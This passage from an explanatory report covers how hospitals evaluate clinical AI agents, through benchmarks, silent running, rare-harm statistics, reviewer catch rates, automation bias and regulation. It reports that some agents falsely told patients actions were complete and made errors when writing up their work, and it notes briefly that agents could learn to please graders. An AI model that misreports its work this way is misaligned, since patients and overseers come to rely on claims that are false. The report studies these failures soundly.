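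Other products differ in how much they do. OpenAI's connection to Epic, combined with a plugin for public sources such as PubMed, lets a clinician ask what has changed in a chart and then look up the evidence, according to the analysis firm Galen Growth. Epic's own AI tool for clinicians, Art, also drafts notes from conversations and picks out diagnoses and orders. At MUSC Health in South Carolina, a voice agent named Emily handles pharmacy work and connects to the Epic record (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*). Heidi, which started with automatic note-taking, released agents in October 2026 that carry out tasks arising from a visit (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*).

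Epic is moving in the same direction. Its newest outpatient tool, which went live first at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, still mainly draws information from the record (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). But in October the company launched Connectors, which let its agents perform tasks in other companies' software (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). For 2027, Epic plans connections in both directions, so outside agents could work in its records too. Developers are already discussing which tasks those agents may perform, who controls their access and who pays (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*).

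Hospitals' use of record assistants is far ahead of the evidence about them. By May 2025, 374 of Epic's customers used its generative AI, according to company slides hosted by the University of Texas System (2025). Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) puts the use of Epic's chart summaries at more than 16 million a month. Idem Labs is a small firm that argues for outside evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that use has outpaced testing, but even a tenth of that number would be far more than the 706 summaries that Bodanki and colleagues examined. None of the live studies described here measured an agent that places orders.

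### Live results beside benchmark scores

A benchmark has a known right answer for every task, so it can report how often an agent succeeds. In a hospital, nobody knows the right answer until someone checks, so researchers measure whatever they can observe:

| Setting | Use | Errors | Time | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Luc | Logs | Voluntary ratings | None | None |
| ChatEHR's chat window | Logs | Automated check of 719 summaries | Assumed savings | None |
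| IP Insights, seven hospitals | Survey | Automated check of 671 summaries | Survey of expected savings | None reported |
| AI Consult, Kenya | How far staff followed warnings | Expert review of 1,000 warnings | Length of consultation | Treatment failure within 14 days |

None of these studies tests whether a better benchmark score leads to fewer errors or healthier patients. The Kenyan trial comes closest to measuring patient benefit, but it used a single model. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the first study, notes that scores on HealthBench doubled between GPT-4o and its later model o3, while use in real clinics grew slowly. A newer model would probably give better advice than the one in the trial. The benefit to patients would depend partly on whether clinical officers followed that advice more often.

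Hospitals use benchmarks to choose models. Saint-Luc tests each new model on MedQA and on its own set of tasks before a group of physicians tries it on real patients. Since the best models now score almost the same on MedQA, the choice has to depend mostly on the hospital's own tasks and the physicians' trial. Stanford used results from MedHELM to help decide which models ChatEHR offers. When Shah and colleagues later sorted users' requests by task, only ten of the twenty most common tasks matched one in MedHELM. They concluded that no set of benchmarks can anticipate all the uses of an open chat window.

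The automations are easier to test because each one does the same job every time. For each, Stanford keeps a set of real cases with clinicians' answers, reruns the set whenever the underlying model changes, and adds staff verdicts from routine use. After several model changes, these records could be used to check whether clinicians on the ward agree more often with models that score higher on the stored cases. Shah and colleagues have not yet reported such a comparison.

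## What an evaluation would need to show before clinical use

Research on clinical agents consists mostly of technical validation and proofs of concept, with little evaluation in routine practice, according to a review by Ardic (2026). A hospital therefore has to gather much of the evidence itself, in stages that expose patients to risk only gradually. How far it has to go depends on what the agent will do:

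| What the agent does | Who can catch a mistake | Evidence needed before routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a value | The person who asked, if the answer links to its source | A benchmark of lookups, a re-run on local charts, a short silent run |
| Drafts an order for signature | The clinician who signs | The same, plus a measured rate at which signers catch wrong drafts, and the time this takes them |
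| Places orders alone | Perhaps nobody, until the patient reacts | All of that, plus thousands of clean cases, a controlled trial and continuous monitoring |

Even a reading agent needs tests on charts where the right answer is "nothing found".

### A benchmark, then the hospital's own records

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling agents out, because a passing score shows only that an agent can do the work on another hospital's charts, usually in software the buyer won't be using. The benchmark also has to match the intended task, since a model that does well on short tasks can fail at long ones.

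Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, writing in *PLOS Medicine* in July 2026, want benchmarks to grade the agent's steps as well as its final result. They propose three dimensions. Action appropriateness measures whether each step made sense when the agent took it. Process safety measures whether the agent avoided dangerous steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for reasons not to give it. Resource stewardship measures whether it avoided unnecessary tests, referrals and costs. Panels of clinicians would define an acceptable range of practice instead of one right answer. In the adrenal case, several hydrocortisone doses could then pass, while starting fludrocortisone would fail on safety however complete the rest of the plan was.

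This would address the main complaints about all-or-nothing rubrics, including that they ignore unneeded tests. It would also take a lot of expert time, as the article acknowledges, and agents could still learn to please the graders. The article calls for stricter evaluation of agents that do clinical work on their own but sets no pass marks.

The next stage is to run the agent, in the software the hospital would actually use, on a few hundred of the hospital's own past cases. This exposes local codes, abbreviations and dosing protocols that a public benchmark can't contain. It also shows whether settings chosen elsewhere still work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a checker that looks for facts missing from AI-written notes. On their constructed test notes, it caught 24.6 percent of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent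 of the complete notes. On notes written by three commercial products, the same checker with the same rule caught 51.7 percent and raised false alarms on 22.4 percent. A hospital that had planned its staffing around the first figure would have faced eight times as many false alarms. (The consultations behind the notes were acted or invented, so the rates could shift again with real patients.)

If the agent proposes a treatment that the patient didn't get, old records can't show how the patient would have done on it.

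### What to measure besides the success rate

Errors need weights. In a two-month pilot of an AI scribe, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians scored each error they found from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They evaluated only 356 of the 7,545 notes, but a hospital could use the same scale for orders. Suppose two agents each draft 1,000 orders:

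| | Errors | Severity of each | Error rate | Total severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 1 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Agent B | 4 | 5 | 0.4% | 20 |

Agent B has a five times lower error rate and no higher total severity, but it is the one that might kill a patient. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, therefore recommends reporting the rate of unsafe actions, a severity-weighted version of that rate, and a separate count of the most severe events, with zero tolerance for those. It also recommends that evaluators state which rules define "unsafe", who applied them and how often the markers agreed.

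Testing repeatability takes more runs than most benchmarks use, because an agent that fails a task one time in ten will still pass three runs in a row 73 percent of the time.

To show that an agent knows when to stop, an evaluation needs to report at least how often the agent hands a case over and how often it is wrong on the cases it keeps. An agent that hands over every case is safe but useless. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, adds four things to measure that a count of injured patients would miss: near misses, failures to escalate, outdated recommendations that the agent keeps making, and hand-offs that go wrong.

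Withholding a prediction can also affect clinicians' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withheld its inaccurate predictions from clinicians making treatment decisions. Seeing the inaccurate predictions raised the clinicians' false positives from 40 to 55 percent, and withholding them brought the rate back to 41 percent. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians missed more true cases than they did with no AI, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

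Agents also need to report accurately what they have finished. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that some weaker agents told patients an action was complete when nothing had happened, which could leave a patient waiting for a refill that nobody had requested. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested radiology agents and found errors only when the agents wrote up their work or claimed to have finished. A hospital can check such claims automatically by searching the record for the order.

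### Silent running

In silent running, the agent works on live cases, but it can't change the record and staff don't see its output. The hospital compares what the agent would have done with what its clinicians did. This can reveal faults that tests on stored charts miss, such as an agent's failure to recheck a chart that staff have since changed.

When the agent and the clinician disagree, the clinician isn't always right, so someone has to judge the two orders without knowing which is which. Silent running also can't show what the agent would do next, because its order never reaches the patient and no follow-up result comes back. Nor can it show whether staff would catch bad drafts, since no one sees them. But it is the safest way to collect the very large number of cases needed to detect rare harms.

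### The arithmetic of rare harm

If an agent's true rate of harmful orders is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n   when n is large
```

| Tests with no harmful order | True rate could still be | Harmful orders a day, at 1,000 orders |
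|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 630 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1 every ten days |

The top row is realistic, because MedAgentBench has only three tasks that require a drug order. The figures are upper limits, so the true rate of harmful orders may be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that. A single harmful order in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000.

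The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the real work. Running 100 charts 300 times each produces 30,000 tests but covers only 100 patients. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops related statistical guarantees for agents, warns that they hold only under assumptions that the audits don't test.

The evidence is weaker for small patient groups. If 2 percent of the 30,000 cases concern patients on dialysis, the test includes only 600 such cases. Even if none of them results in a harmful order, the true rate for dialysis patients could still be as high as 1 in 200. A hospital can hardly run enough cases for every small group, but it can oversample the groups most sensitive to dosing errors and bar the agent from acting on the other small groups.

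### Whether approval by a clinician helps

Having a clinician approve every order lowers this burden only as far as the clinician catches the bad ones:

```
harmful orders that reach patients = harmful drafts × (1 − catch rate)
clean tests needed for 1 in 10,000 ≈ 30,000 × (1 − catch rate)
```

Several studies have measured catch rates, though not for agents drafting orders on a ward:

| Reviewers and errors | Caught | Clean tests needed |
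|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 30,000 |
| Physicians, planted errors | a quarter to a third | 20,000 to 22,500 |
| Clinicians looking for omissions, with the source alongside | 50.4% | about 15,000 |
| Two junior pharmacists, inappropriate prescriptions | 55% | about 13,500 |
| Intensive care physicians, dangerous doses | 83% | about 5,100 |
| The same two pharmacists, with AI alerts | 98% | about 500 |

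Fox and colleagues took the two figures on planted errors and omissions from earlier research. The 83 percent comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The study put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a scripted nurse, and showed them invented AI doses for patients with sepsis. The physicians either stopped the dose or asked for senior help in 92 percent of the unsafe cases. They also stopped 29 percent of the safe doses, which would mean nearly 300 needless stops for every 1,000 safe orders.

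These physicians worked under favorable conditions for catching errors. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the physicians had been told that the system had not yet been tested on live patients. A third of the recommendations they saw were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees only one harmful order in several thousand will probably be less alert.

The pharmacist figures come from *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study of 213 prescriptions at a Chinese teaching hospital. With alerts from a local model, the pharmacists caught 61 of 62 inappropriate prescriptions, up from 34, and their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. Most of the errors were drugs that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, and the sample contained no dangerous drug interactions. Sixty-two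 cases are also too few to estimate such a high catch rate precisely. If the true rate were 91 percent, which is consistent with the data, the hospital would need about 2,600 clean tests, not 500.

Catch rates matter during testing too, because a test can look clean when the checker has missed a harmful order. If checkers recognize 55 percent of harmful orders and find none in 30,000 tests, the results support an upper limit of 1.8 in 10,000 on the rate of harm. Checking that many tests at the unaided pharmacists' speed would take one person about seven months of full-time work.

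#### When the draft sways the reviewer

An approver also sees the agent's answer before forming an opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

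Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course could consult GPT-4o on six written cases. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, and those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found weaker evidence of the same effect. Physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion from the software in about 56 percent of cases when they could see it and 39 percent when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool also raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the physician's top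 three from 62.3 to 74.6 percent, so a tool can improve physicians' diagnoses overall even if its errors sometimes mislead them.

The laboratory results may overstate the problem in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist visits. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. That is evidence against wholesale copying, though it doesn't show how the physicians handled the chatbot's mistakes. Better design also helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a traffic-light signal based on how three other models rated each piece of advice. When half the advice was wrong, physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

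#### Automatic checks and rejected orders

Hospitals can put automatic checks in front of the human reviewer. In the radiology test, fixed rules and a checking model together removed about a third of the high-severity errors, and a larger checking model removed no more. Ghafouri found a similar limit in a simulated record system, where combining six model graders raised a detection score only from 0.81 to 0.85 because they mostly missed the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends this reasoning to clinicians, arguing that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers fail on different cases. If the alert system and the agent run on similar models, the pharmacists' 98 percent may not hold.

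A visit can contain diagnostic errors even when the tool raises no alert. In the first Penda study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, physicians reviewing the notes found such errors in 20.5 percent of the visits that the tool had marked green.

After a reviewer rejects a bad order, the agent still has to do something else. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) followed agents after their first error in three sets of cases. A bare rejection fixed the error by the next checkpoint in 16 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the set, hardly better than the 24 percent with no intervention. A structured correction fixed 67 to 79 percent, so a "reject" button with no space for reasons would be a poor safeguard in clinical use. But a new, potentially harmful problem followed in 28 to 33 percent of the corrected cases, so the reviewer has to read the second draft as carefully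 as the first.

Approving 1,000 orders a day would take staff about 39 hours at the unaided pharmacists' pace, and about 19 at their pace with alerts. Drafts can save less time than expected. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might cancel out. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own testing, since workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. A hospital can test its review by planting wrong drafts in a test copy of its record system and counting how many its own staff sign.

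### A staged release in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began piloting a version of this path, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, which is an easier task than choosing a new treatment.

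According to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and physicians review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. Fortune (2026) reports the first threshold as 250 renewals per category of drug, which would be much stricter. If none of the first 250 patients received a harmful renewal, the true rate could still be 1.2 percent. If none of the 1,250 patients did, it could still be 0.24 percent, or up to 24 patients in every 10,000. The founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year.

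In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A disagreement does not necessarily mean harm, and some may have been matters of judgment. But a 9 percent disagreement rate is far too high to accept without knowing what each disagreement was about. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

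### Trials that follow patients

Decisions that are judged to be good can still fail to help patients, and a controlled trial is the only stage of evaluation that directly tests whether patients benefit. Festor and colleagues point to an alert for sudden kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in live use. In Kenya, AI Consult clearly improved clinical officers' notes and treatment plans but had no detectable effect on treatment failure.

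The nephrology roadmap would give patient outcomes a smaller role because they depend on much besides the agent and take a long time to appear. It argues that a trial finding no short-term difference in outcomes shouldn't count against an agent that has made care more reliable. This is reasonable for an agent that chases overdue blood tests, since the benefit of getting those tests done is already well established. The argument is weaker for an agent that chooses drugs, because the Kenyan trial shows that a better treatment plan may not make the patient much healthier.

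Trials are also poor at finding rare harm. Even if AI Consult had harmed none of the 4,693 patients in its arm of the Kenyan trial, the true rate could have been about 1 in 1,600. A trial therefore can't replace the large clean record from silent and supervised running, but it is still needed because that record can't show benefit.

### After an update

This evidence applies only to one model in one harness. When the vendor replaces the model, or the hospital edits the prompt or changes a laboratory code, the earlier test results no longer describe the system in use. Repeating 30,000 tests for every change is impractical. Stanford's practice of rerunning stored cases whenever the model changes is a sensible minimum, but its ability to detect new faults depends on the number of cases. A set of 300 has a 95 percent chance of exposing a new fault that affects 1 percent of cases, but only a 26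 percent chance if the fault affects 1 in 1,000.

After a substantial update, the hospital could run the agent silently again or require approval of every order, then relax these controls as cases without problems accumulate. *Beyond Component Testing* suggests using a threshold on the rate of unsafe actions mainly to spot trends and trigger retesting. A single severe event should stop the agent whatever the rate.

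### Reporting guidelines and the law

Researchers have agreed on what studies of clinical AI should report, but not on what results are good enough. Under DECIDE-AI (2022), which covers the first small studies in live care, researchers should report the exact version of the system, how staff used it, when they disagreed with it, what errors occurred and what changed during the study. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, set reporting standards for the protocols and results of randomized trials, respectively. All three predate agents that write to the patient record, so a study of such an agent should also publish its permissions and the log of its actions.

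In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016, and the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. Exempt software must meet four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The fourth condition, as the law firm Covington (2026) describes it, is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on the software.

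A tool that drafts an order and shows its reasons might qualify for the exemption from FDA review. An agent that places orders on its own would appear not to qualify, because no professional reviews them. The FDA does not review the evidence for exempt software before sale, so the hospital has to do so. An approval step may meet the exemption's wording without protecting anyone if staff click through it in two seconds.

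The FDA has been loosening its rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the guidance without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner presented the guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". A day later, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

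In the European Union, medical software has to comply with the medical device regulations now and with the AI Act later. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the Act's high-risk rules, which require human oversight. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* release of June 29, 2026, announced that these rules are delayed until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Where device law already has similar requirements, the Commission can limit the Act's application. According to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, a separate proposal from the Commission's health department would remove medical devices from the high-risk regime and was still under negotiation in the spring.

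The FDA's four conditions and the EU's dates don't specify how many clean cases an agent needs or what catch rate its reviewers should reach.

### The cost of waiting

People who want agents adopted faster argue that patients are already being harmed without them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors permanently disable or kill 795,000 people a year in the United States. The two pharmacists working alone missed 45 percent of the inappropriate prescriptions. Patients in Utah can run out of blood pressure tablets because they can't find or afford a doctor to renew them, and Doctronic's founders say that a renewal through their system almost always takes less than 30 minutes. In Europe, ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that many providers put off even note-taking tools because they are unsure how the rules will apply.

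The strongest part of this case is that agents should be compared with current care. If a hospital's doctors make 1 harmful order in 1,000 and it demands no more than 1 in 10,000 from an agent, it will reject an agent that would have made patients safer. Hospitals should measure current care with the same graders and the same definition of harm, but few do. The estimate of 795,000 shows how much room there is for improvement, but not that any agent would deliver that improvement. An agent can also repeat the same mistake across thousands of patients before anyone notices, which no single doctor can.

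The downside of waiting also varies by task. It is greatest where the agent's work is narrow and easy to reverse, or where patients would otherwise get no care at all, as with some renewals. A hospital can reduce it further by starting with a randomly chosen half of its wards. Patients there get the agent without delay, and the other wards provide the comparison that the Kenyan researchers needed a separate trial to obtain.
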